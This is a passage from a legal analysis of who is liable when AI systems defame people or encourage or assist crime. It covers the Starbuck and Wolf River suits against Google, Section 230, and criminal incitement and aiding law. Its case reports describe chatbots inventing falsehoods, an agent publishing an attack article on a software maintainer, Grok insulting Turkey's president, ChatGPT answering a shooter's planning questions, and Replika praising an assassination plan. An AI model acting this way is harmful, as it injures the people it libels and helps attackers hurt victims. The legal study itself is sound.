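On actual malice, Google argued that its products warn users about errors, and that Starbuck had not disclosed what his letters said or shown that they reached the engineers responsible. Adams would not consider the warnings without evidence of what users had seen. She thought the letters might have described the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them but did nothing. She accepted that Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the statements,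 but there was hardly any case law on who those individuals are when an AI system produces the words. She wrote that running such a system is "certainly a team effort", and she was not prepared to rule out Google's lawyers as among those responsible.

Adams counted three other allegations in Starbuck's favour: Starbuck had complained on X, Google's AI had invented sources for its claims, and it had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. She called the bias theory "sensational" but declined to rule it out before any evidence was available. Volokh had already dismissed such admissions as "red herrings" in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He is surely right, because a chatbot's account of its makers' motives is just more output. He considered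 the complaints to Google a much more serious basis for the claim.

The decision lets the case go ahead but does not find that Google defamed anyone. At this stage, Delaware requires only that success be possible, which is easier to meet than the federal courts' requirement that a claim be plausible. Google had also agreed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Cason ruled on evidence after both sides had investigated the facts, whereas Adams had only Starbuck's allegations, so the two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Starbuck will still have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

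### Private claimants and *Wolf River v. Google*

Actual malice should matter less to Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, cited sources that did not contain this claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive told them the claim was false.

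Wolf River sued that month in a Minnesota state court. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Volokh thinks Wolf River's case is "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones, because it appears to be a private figure and can point to lost business (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026)). If the courts agree that it is a private figure, it could recover proven losses by showing negligence, without having to find a Google employee who knew about the false claim.

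The only ruling so far concerns procedure, not fault. Google tried to move the case to federal court in June 2025, and a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of Volokh's posts about AI libel, includes no later decision in the case. Its newest entry is the *Starbuck* ruling.

### Carrying on after a complaint

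Volokh mainly argues that an AI company can acquire actual malice by ignoring a complaint. He begins with a man he calls R.R., about whom ChatGPT invented a federal prosecution and newspaper quotations. Nobody at OpenAI could have known when designing the system that it would do this. But if R.R. tells the company, and someone there confirms that the quotations appear nowhere, that person knows the claim is false. If the company could block the claim and doesn't, it knowingly publishes a falsehood each time the chatbot repeats the claim.

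In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh suggests that an AI company keep a list of claims it knows are false and check the model's answers against it before users see them. The company would not have to retrain the model or catch every variation. It also could not avoid liability by leaving complaints unread. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper whose staff had not bothered to listen to tapes that might have disproved its story, and called this "purposeful avoidance of the truth".

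He also answers the objection that no employee wrote the words. A bookshop doesn't write its books either, but it can be liable for selling one after learning that it contains a libel. The 1952 Californian case *Hellar v. Bianco* is an even closer parallel to an unattended machine. Someone had written on a tavern's toilet wall that a woman was sexually available, and had given her phone number. Her husband rang to ask the bartender to remove it. The bartender said he was busy and would do it when he got around to it, and the writing was still there later that evening. An appeals court held that a jury could find the tavern's owner responsible for publishing it.

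One reply is that the filter might not work, because a chatbot rarely repeats itself word for word. A narrow filter would miss variations, and a broad one would block true statements about the person. Volokh accepts this, but would make the company prove that no reasonable filter exists. Another reply is that an AI answer is a useful first attempt at research, which users can check before relying on it. Volokh calls this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*). It applies better to a journalist like Riehl than to Wolf River's customers, who simply cancelled.

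A more troubling objection is that people could use complaints to suppress the truth. A company that risks a lawsuit by leaving an answer up and loses almost nothing by blocking it will probably block it without checking the complaint. Volokh himself describes this problem for social networks. He would limit AI companies' duty to falsehoods that are easy to check, such as invented quotations. They would not have to investigate genuine disputes about facts.

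Two lawsuits by Sergii Grybniak, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, show how narrow that category could be. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court found against him only on registration, and he settled the rest without admitting fraud. He alleges that AI systems run by Google and X generated statements that a federal court had held him responsible for deception, and continued to do so after he complained (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026)). Checking his complaint would have required someone at each company to read the judgment and the settlement and understand how they differed, which is still much less work than investigating whether he committed fraud.

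Volokh presents the theory as tentative, and no court has yet found an AI company liable on it. *Walters* did not test it because Walters never asked for a retraction. Starbuck's case will test it if the evidence supports his account of his letters. The theory also works better for chatbots than for agents that write articles. A chatbot may repeat a falsehood whenever someone asks about the same person, so a complaint gives the company warning of a particular claim. An agent like MJ Rathbun may never repeat itself, and the deployer could not predict from a complaint about its article on Shambaugh what the agent will invent about the next maintainer.

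### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 is a federal law from 1996 that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Under it, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" counts as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but not Facebook, even if Facebook knew the post was false.

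Section 230 does not protect a company's own content. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and a company whose model composes a false accusation seems to fit that description. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer discuss why the section does not protect AI-generated content. None of Google's three arguments for dismissing *Starbuck* relied on Section 230. An AI company would have a better argument for protection if its system had accurately summarised a false claim on someone else's website, because the falsehood would then have come from another provider. The Supreme Court has not settled whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content.

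A deployer might also invoke the section, since it protects users as well as providers. MJ Rathbun's deployer could argue that the words came from the companies behind the models. The answer would be that someone who sets up an agent, gives it a personality and tells it to blog is at least partly responsible for creating the blog. The service that hosts the blog has a much stronger claim to protection because it only stored the text.

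Section 230's effect on a criminal case depends on whether the charge is state or federal. The section bars liability under any state law that conflicts with it, and courts have applied this to criminal laws as well as civil ones. In 2018, Congress made an exception for some state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution. The section has no effect on federal criminal law. A website could therefore use it as a defense to a state charge of criminal libel over a user's post, but nobody can use it as a defense to a federal charge of sending threats.

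Some reformers would combine Section 230 with a duty to respond to complaints. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, published a proposal to treat an AI provider as the source of a falsehood only if several conditions were met, including proof of actual harm and an unreasonable failure to act after notice. That would give AI companies more protection than the statute's current wording appears to give them. A private claimant like Wolf River, which might otherwise need to prove only negligence, would lose unless it had first complained and the company had failed to respond.

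### Criminal defamation and insult

In 1962 Jim Garrison, the district attorney of New Orleans, told a press conference that eight local judges were lazy and were obstructing his investigations into vice. Louisiana convicted him of criminal defamation. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), holding that the rule from *Sullivan* applies to prosecutions too. Under that rule, a state cannot punish criticism of how officials do their jobs unless the speaker knew it was false or had a "high degree of awareness" that it probably was. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

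About a dozen states still have criminal defamation laws, and prosecutors rarely use them. New Hampshire's law requires more than *Garrison* does. The speaker must purposely communicate information that they know is false and know will tend to expose someone to hatred, contempt or ridicule. Police there arrested Robert Frese in 2018 for writing online that a police chief had covered up for a corrupt officer. They later dropped the charge, but a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022. Under a law like this, a deployer who had never read the agent's article could not be convicted, even if they had thought the agent would probably libel someone eventually. In England, Parliament abolished criminal libel in 2009.

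Other countries punish insults as well as false statements of fact. In Turkey, insulting the president carries up to four years in prison. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answered Turkish users on X with vulgar abuse of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The chief prosecutor's office in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court blocked access in Turkey to some of Grok's posts, reportedly about 50.

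Reports at the time named no suspect and mentioned no charges. The authorities can block posts without deciding who meant to insult anyone, but a conviction would require that decision, because Turkish criminal law requires intention unless a statute says otherwise. Under that law, intention includes foreseeing a result, accepting it and going ahead anyway. Days earlier, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. That instruction might help show that someone at xAI accepted that Grok would cause offence, but it is weak evidence that anyone had the Turkish president in mind. The users who provoked Grok would be easier to prosecute if they had asked for the insults.

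### The MJ Rathbun article

Much of the article about Shambaugh is opinion, which American defamation law protects unless it implies a false statement of fact. Nobody can prove or disprove that he was guarding a "little fiefdom". The agent introduced its theory about his insecurity with the words "Here's what I think actually happened", so readers could see that it was guessing. The accusation of prejudice is also opinion, because the article gave the reason for it, that he had rejected code from an AI.

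The agent also made factual claims about what Shambaugh had done. It accused him of hypocrisy by comparing his decision with his own record of contributions, and he says that it presented invented details as fact. Each claim needs separate examination, because the article could be cruel and unfair and still contain little that a court would call defamatory. A false statement that he had hidden comments from other bots would be factual, but it would be unlikely to do serious harm to his reputation. It would be more serious to claim falsely that he had accepted worse code from himself or his friends, because that would suggest he was dishonest in his work.

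The deployer could not rely on the reasoning in *Walters* as easily as OpenAI did. Riehl had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's answer, but the article appeared on a public blog, and most of its readers knew nothing about the agent. Some commenters sided with the agent, which suggests they believed at least part of the article.

Shambaugh was probably a private figure when the article appeared. He later became well known for his response to it, but the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure by defaming them. The defence could say that he had entered an existing public debate about AI-written code by enforcing matplotlib's policy, though a volunteer's routine decision on one proposal is weak support for that argument. If he was a private figure, he would need to prove only negligence and some actual injury. He could argue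 that the operator was careless to give the agent a blog and tell it to post often, but not read the posts.

If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, the deployer's account would be a strong defence, because someone who has never seen a statement cannot easily have had serious doubts about its truth. The loose wording of SOUL.md, such as "Everything else is fair game", might show that the deployer was indifferent to what the agent did, but *St. Amant* requires more than indifference. Shambaugh would need evidence that the deployer knew the agent invented facts about people and avoided reading the blog for that reason.

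The six days after publication are harder for the deployer to explain. Courts generally judge actual malice at the moment of publication, but the deployer still controlled the blog afterwards, much as the tavern owner in *Hellar* controlled the wall. If the deployer learned that the article contained false statements of fact, leaving them up could amount to continuing to publish them. To use this argument, Shambaugh would have to show that the deployer knew about the specific falsehoods, and not just about the anger at the article.

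He would also have to find out who the deployer is. American courts protect speakers' anonymity. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a claimant must produce evidence for the parts of the claim within their control before a court will order an internet company to identify an anonymous speaker.

The claim would be simpler in Canada. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026), in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, describe what is plainly the same incident and note that a Canadian claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless or meant harm. They think a court could find that a deployer helped publish a defamatory post by giving the agent its role and objectives, or by failing to install safeguards.

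If the deployer truly didn't know what the article said when the agent published it, a prosecutor in a state like New Hampshire would have almost no case. If the deployer directed or approved the attack, a prosecution is possible in principle, but the prosecutor would still have to identify a damaging factual claim in the article that the deployer knew was false.

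## Incitement and encouragement of crime

An AI agent can also do harm by persuading or helping someone else to commit a crime. That person is guilty in the usual way, but prosecutors may also want to charge whoever is behind the agent. In the United States, they would normally have to prove incitement, solicitation, or aiding and abetting. All three generally require intent, so recklessness is not enough, though it might be enough to convict a deployer over a threat.

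### The *Brandenburg* test

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to film a rally on an Ohio farm in 1964. He told the crowd, some of them armed, that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). It held that a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action.

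The words "directed to" make the speaker's aim part of the test. The lawless action must also be imminent, which protects someone who calls for an uprising at some indefinite future time. And it must be likely, so someone who calls for a riot with no one around to hear has not committed incitement.

*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strictly the Court applies these requirements. Police were clearing anti-war demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly that they would take the street later. Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Hess was not addressing anyone in particular and, at worst, was advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time. The Indiana courts had relied on the tendency of his words to lead to violence, but the Court held that this was not enough without evidence that he intended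 immediate disorder.

Threats require only recklessness, while incitement requires intent. In *Counterman*, the Court explained that the standards differ because incitement is so close to political protest. If recklessness were enough for incitement, anyone who gave a furious speech about police brutality could go to prison for knowing that some of the audience might riot. Incitement also causes harm less directly, since a threat itself frightens its target, but incitement leads to violence only if a listener acts on it.

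*Brandenburg* also limits civil claims. In 1982, the Court applied it to protect Charles Evers's boycott speeches in a lawsuit by shopkeepers who wanted compensation for lost business. Someone injured by a rioter therefore can't avoid the intent requirement by suing the speaker for carelessness.

### An agent's unplanned call to violence

Suppose a campaign group gives an agent its social media account and tells it to keep supporters engaged during a protest outside a courthouse. The agent follows the live posts and writes to the thousands of people there, "The judge is leaving by the side door. Stop the car and drag him out," and some of them do.

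The violence was imminent and likely, but nobody in the group wrote, expected or wanted the message. The group's organisers are therefore not guilty of incitement, and a prosecutor cannot charge the agent. The attackers are guilty of attacking the judge, but nobody is criminally responsible for urging them to do it.

The organisers would probably escape conviction even if they knew that the agent had made similar calls before. For a threat, that history would be strong evidence of recklessness, but recklessness is not enough for incitement. If one of them read the message, saw the crowd moving towards the side door and reposted it, however, a jury could infer intention from the repost. The case is harder if an organiser read the message and did nothing. *Counterman* suggests that knowledge may satisfy the intent requirement, but the prosecution would still have to treat leaving the message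 up as an act.

A prosecutor might reply that *Brandenburg* exists to protect speakers, and no human speaker chose the agent's words. If a court agreed that the First Amendment did not protect the agent's message, a legislature could make recklessness sufficient for conviction. But that would require a new offence. The federal riot statute, for example, requires "intent" to incite a riot, even if the Constitution would allow a lower standard.

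### Solicitation

Solicitation means asking someone to commit a particular crime. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is guilty if they command, encourage or request the crime with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. Unlike incitement, solicitation does not require the crime to be imminent or likely. A man who offers an acquaintance $500 to burn down a warehouse next month has committed solicitation even if the acquaintance refuses.

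An agent could easily send that offer, and Krook's example of agents hiring people for errands shows how it might find someone to accept. But the deployer is guilty of solicitation only if they wanted the warehouse to burn. A deployer who told the agent to "deal with" a competitor might have wanted only lower prices.

Courts may require intent even when a statute appears to punish any encouragement. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a federal law against anyone who "encourages or induces" a foreigner to enter or live in the country illegally. Helaman Hansen had sold hundreds of people a false route to citizenship through adult adoption. He argued that the law was broad enough to cover ordinary advice and advocacy. The Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only intentional solicitation and assistance, which the First Amendment does not protect. On that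 reading, an agent's accidental encouragement would not make its deployer guilty.

### Aiding and abetting

Someone who aids and abets a crime helps another person commit it and is guilty of the same offence. The *Model Penal Code* requires the helper to act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. Federal law also requires intention, but in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court held that a person who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of what it involves has the required intention. A getaway driver who knows all about the robbery is therefore guilty even if he says he never cared whether it succeeded.

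Speech can count as aiding a crime. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland, closely following the instructions in the book *Hit Man*. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, which argued that the First Amendment protected the book. For the purposes of that argument, Paladin conceded that it had intended to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court let the case go ahead, holding that *Brandenburg* does not protect speech that amounts to aiding and abetting. Paladin later settled.

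Under *Rice*, a company can't escape liability merely because its assistance consisted of information. But the publisher in that case conceded the hardest element to prove, that it intended to help murderers. A general-purpose chatbot's maker would not concede this, so a claimant would have to prove intent from the evidence.

### *Twitter v. Taamneh* and general assistance

On New Year's Day 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that allows claims against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State recruited and raised money on their platforms, had failed to remove the group, and had recommended its posts to users.

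In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack. The companies had treated Islamic State like other users, and their algorithms matched posts to people's interests regardless of content. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court would not hold a company responsible for a crime just because it knew that some criminals used its service and did too little to stop them. It applied the same approach in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), where Mexico had accused American gun makers of aiding dealers who supplied drug cartels.

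*Taamneh* is a civil case, but if knowledge of widespread misuse is not enough to make a defendant liable for damages, it is unlikely to support a murder conviction.

*Taamneh* leaves room for claims against AI companies. The Court said a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group amounted to helping with an attack. It also described the platforms' role as passive, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer to each question, which is more active than hosting a video. But a plaintiff would still have to prove that someone at the company consciously took part in the crime.

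### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder and are seeking the death penalty. More than 200 AI messages are in evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

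ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that Ikner asked ChatGPT how many victims it usually took for a shooting to get into the media, then asked, "What about 3 plus at FSU?" ChatGPT replied that such a shooting "would almost certainly receive national media coverage". He also asked about shotguns, Glock handguns and their safety mechanisms, and whether school shooters went to maximum security prisons.

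When Ikner asked about the student union, ChatGPT told him it was busiest between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m., and the shooting took place within those hours. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* reports that he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun three minutes before he allegedly opened fire, and ChatGPT explained how. According to Orlando Weekly, ChatGPT answered his questions about guns without asking why he wanted to know. It also warned him that a 9mm cartridge would be dangerous in a shotgun.

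James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, says that ChatGPT advised Ikner on what type of gun and matching ammunition to use and when to go to campus to encounter more people. In a later statement quoted in MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026), he said that AI "picks the hour, chooses the place". In the published extracts, ChatGPT supplied the hour, but Ikner named the university and the student union himself. None of them shows ChatGPT urging him to shoot anyone, so the case looks much more like aiding and abetting than incitement.

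### The Florida investigation of OpenAI

Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs. He was running for election that November (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). "If ChatGPT were a person," he said, "it would be facing charges for murder." OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters answered that ChatGPT had given factual responses with information widely available on the internet, and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She added that OpenAI had contacted the police about the suspect's account after the shooting.

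The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists what prosecutors demanded in their subpoenas:

- OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police, from March 2024 to April 2026
- charts of its executives and managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting
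- a list of everyone working on ChatGPT on those dates
- its public statements about the shooting

These records could show who was responsible for safety and what they were supposed to do about dangerous users. They would be less useful for proving what those people knew, because the published list does not mention internal emails, safety test results, or records of whether an employee had looked at Ikner's account.

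The same month, Uthmeier widened the investigation to cover the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, whose suspected killer had also used ChatGPT. On 1 June his office brought a separate civil case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Florida state court. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages" because the company released ChatGPT carelessly and made misleading claims about it. The office seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", alleging that he chose which features went into production.

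The language resembles a criminal charge, but the lawsuit relies on consumer protection law and public nuisance, a civil claim against conduct that harms the community. Florida can win on those grounds without proving that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting to happen. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two shooting cases to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals.

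Victims and their families have sued too. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI later moved to dismiss three lawsuits, arguing that it was not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT was not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

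In September a federal judge sent the state's lawsuit back to the Florida court where it began (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The request cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Those incidents might persuade a judge that OpenAI has trouble controlling its agents, but they are little evidence of what anyone at the company knew about Ikner.

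By the end of September, Uthmeier's office had announced no criminal charges against OpenAI or its staff. Ikner's trial has been moved from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

### "If ChatGPT were a person"

The attorney general's argument is clearly strong. Suppose a gun shop employee had spent two hours answering these questions by text message. By the time Ikner asked about the safety on his shotgun, the employee would surely have suspected what he was planning. If the employee answered anyway, a jury might well conclude that they meant to help him.

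Even then, the answers alone would not make the employee guilty of murder. According to the press release announcing the investigation, Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who commits it. The release did not mention the mental element. Florida's standard jury instructions also require that the helper had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". An employee who answered each question without connecting them would be innocent, even if Ikner received the same answers.

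The comparison therefore assumes what prosecutors would have to prove, because people who imagine a person reading the messages also imagine that person realising what they meant. ChatGPT is not a person whom Florida can charge, so prosecutors would need to prove that someone at OpenAI had the conscious intent. As far as is publicly known, no employee read Ikner's messages before the shooting. Their presence on the company's servers does not prove that anyone there knew about them, just as the stories in the *New York Times*'s files did not prove knowledge in *Sullivan*.

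When deciding whether to remove a bot's post, a platform can assume under the *Online Safety Act 2023* that there is a person behind the bot. A criminal court, however, cannot convict a company on the basis that a hypothetical employee would have been guilty.

Uthmeier seems aware of the problem. In April he acknowledged that he was not certain OpenAI was criminally liable, and said investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that in September Uthmeier asked of the company's executives, "What intentionality was there?" These are better questions than whether ChatGPT would be a murderer if it were human, but they concern different levels of fault. What someone "should have done" concerns negligence. An executive who knew that shootings like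 this might happen and released the product anyway may have been reckless. Neither negligence nor recklessness is enough to make the company an accomplice to murder.

The civil complaint's allegation that OpenAI suppressed safety warnings would also not prove intention. If true, it could show that executives knew ChatGPT might help violent people, but they could have known this while hoping it would never happen. The allegation would be more useful for an offence that does not require intention, such as manslaughter by "culpable negligence" under Florida law, though the prosecution would then also have to show that OpenAI caused deaths that a gunman chose to inflict.

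OpenAI's employees apparently knew much more about another user. In February 2026 an attacker in British Columbia killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the posts had alarmed staff enough that they considered calling the police, but the company decided not to. A prosecutor could at least identify employees who saw this particular user as a danger. But banning someone is poor evidence of wanting them to carry out an attack, and failing to call the police is generally a crime only if the law imposes a duty to do so.

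Uthmeier then proposed changing the law, calling on 8 September for criminal penalties for companies that own, control or distribute an AI product that takes part in a crime. The penalties would apply to companies with "practical control" over how a system is designed, trained, deployed and kept safe, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. He had not yet drafted a bill, and the next regular legislative session begins in March. If practical control were enough, prosecutors would not have to find anyone who intended the crime, which is probably the idea's main attraction.

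### The Chail case

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed." When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". It also told him he could succeed.

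Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to making threats to kill and to having an offensive weapon. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a psychiatric hospital. Chail had been psychotic, and he had previously applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting close to the royal family. The chatbot therefore probably strengthened a plan he already had.

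The court did not have to decide who was responsible for Sarai's words, because Chail's own intention was enough to convict him. In English law, a person commits an offence under the *Serious Crime Act 2007* by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, if they intend that result or believe that the crime will happen and that their act will encourage or assist it. Belief is easier to prove than the purpose that the *Model Penal Code* requires. The offence based on belief still would not have covered Replika's makers, unless one of them had read the conversation and believed that Chail would carry out the attack. The Act also provides that a person does not intend to encourage a crime merely because encouragement was foreseeable.

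Sarai praised the plan itself, which ChatGPT did not do in the published extracts of its answers to Ikner. That praise makes the encouragement easier to prove, but it does not help prosecutors identify a human who intended it.

### Jonathan Hall on chatbots that encourage terrorism

In early 2024 Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, described an experiment on Character.AI, a site where users create chatbots. One bot presented itself as a senior leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. Hall concluded that it was hard to identify anyone who would be legally responsible for what the bot had written, because a chatbot cannot commit a terrorism offence.

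British terrorism law is in other respects much harsher on speakers than *Brandenburg*. Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging terrorism, directly or indirectly. The speaker must intend to encourage members of the public or be reckless about doing so. The prosecution need not prove that an attack was imminent or that anyone was encouraged.

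If an agent publicly praised a bombing and told its followers to copy it, a deployer who knew it was likely to post such things could therefore be at legal risk in Britain but at little risk under American incitement law. The deployer would argue, as they could in a case about threats, that they could not be reckless about encouraging people with words they had never read. The Act also gives defendants who were merely reckless a defence if the statement did not express their views or have their endorsement, and this was clear in the circumstances. An absent deployer might use that defence, although it would be harder if the agent posted under the deployer's own name.

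A deployer can lose that defence after a police officer gives them formal notice that a statement is unlawfully terrorism-related. If they fail without reasonable excuse to remove the statement within two working days, the law treats them as endorsing it.

This offence fits public posts better than private conversations because the statement must be published to members of the public. A chatbot that encourages a single user in private messages may fall outside it, however dangerous the messages are. Hall's experiment and the Chail case both involved conversations of this kind.

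Hall examined generative AI at greater length in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, published in July 2025. He was concerned about chatbots radicalising people one-to-one, as well as about propaganda and help with planning attacks, and he again stressed how hard it would be to hold machines or their creators liable. He recommended that the government consider making it an offence to create or possess a computer program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. The government had already proposed a similar offence for AI tools made to generate sexual images of children.

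Hall's proposed offence would let prosecutors act before a chatbot had radicalised anyone, without having to connect its maker to a particular message or attack. Whoever deliberately built the Islamic State recruiter might be guilty of such an offence. But the word "designed" excludes a general-purpose companion that unexpectedly praises an assassin, such as Replika's Sarai, which was built to be agreeable and agreed with Chail. Texas's AI statute is similarly limited to systems that someone intentionally aims at encouraging crime.

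## Recklessness when the deployer knew only the general risk

Anyone who deploys an AI agent knows there is a general risk that it will write something harmful. That knowledge isn't enough to convict anyone of incitement, but it could matter a great deal in a threat case, where *Counterman* requires only recklessness. No court has said how specific a deployer's awareness must be. The prosecution might have to show that the deployer disregarded the risk of this particular message, the risk of messages of this kind, or just the risk that the agent would do some harm.

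Some lawyers expect prosecutors to fail before they reach that question. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq describes a hypothetical in which a struggling hospital uses an agent to bill the government and instructs it to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent starts using false billing codes that inflate the payments. The article concludes that the people at the hospital are negligent at worst. That is right if nobody noticed anything unusual, but the article doesn't consider recklessness, probably because the fraud statute in the example requires a knowing and wilful scheme. A manager who saw receipts jump, suspected the codes and left the agent running would be reckless. That manager could still avoid a fraud conviction, but might be convicted of an offence that requires only recklessness.

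### This message, this kind of message or some harm

Roy Cunningham tore a gas meter off a cellar wall in England to steal the coins inside. Gas seeped into the house next door and partly suffocated a woman sleeping there. The trial judge told the jury that Cunningham had acted "maliciously" if he had acted wickedly, and they convicted him of endangering her life. In *R v Cunningham* (1957) the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that "maliciously" required him to have foreseen the particular kind of harm that happened and gone ahead anyway. Knowing that he was stealing didn't prove he knew he might gas a neighbour.

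On this approach, a deployer who knows only that an agent could embarrass someone or delete their files is not reckless about a threat of violence. The *Model Penal Code* leads to a similar result because it treats a defendant as reckless about a material element of an offence only if they disregard a risk that the element exists or will result from their conduct.

The prosecution doesn't have to show that the defendant foresaw every detail, however. When an offence consists of recklessly causing a result, the Code allows the actual result to differ from the expected one if the only difference is who was affected, or if the harm is of the same kind and not too remote or accidental. If a deployer knew that the agent might threaten one maintainer, it would be no defence that it threatened another. These rules cover offences defined by their results, so a court would have to extend them by analogy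 to an offence that consists only of sending a threat.

Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* cites *State v. Zeta Chi Fraternity* (1997), a New Hampshire recklessness case involving a much simpler machine. A 19-year-old guest at a fraternity's recruitment party bought beer from a vending machine in the house. The fraternity said its members had voted not to provide beer, but members had told guests about the machine and given them change. The state's highest court upheld the fraternity's conviction for selling alcohol to someone under age. Disregarding an obvious risk of under-age sales was enough, whichever guest bought the beer.

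For threats, the most defensible answer is therefore that the deployer must have been aware of a risk that the agent would produce a message people would take as a threat of violence. A prosecutor will want to describe the risk broadly, as "harmful output", and the defence narrowly, as these words to this person. The definition of the offence should decide how broadly the risk is described. Even a deployer who was aware of the relevant risk could rely on the sealed-envelope footnote in *Counterman* if they had not read the message.

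Defamation of a public figure requires more specific awareness, because a deployer can know that agents often invent things without doubting a particular accusation.

### Testing the definition on an agent

An agent makes each part of the Code's definition of recklessness, "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", harder to apply.

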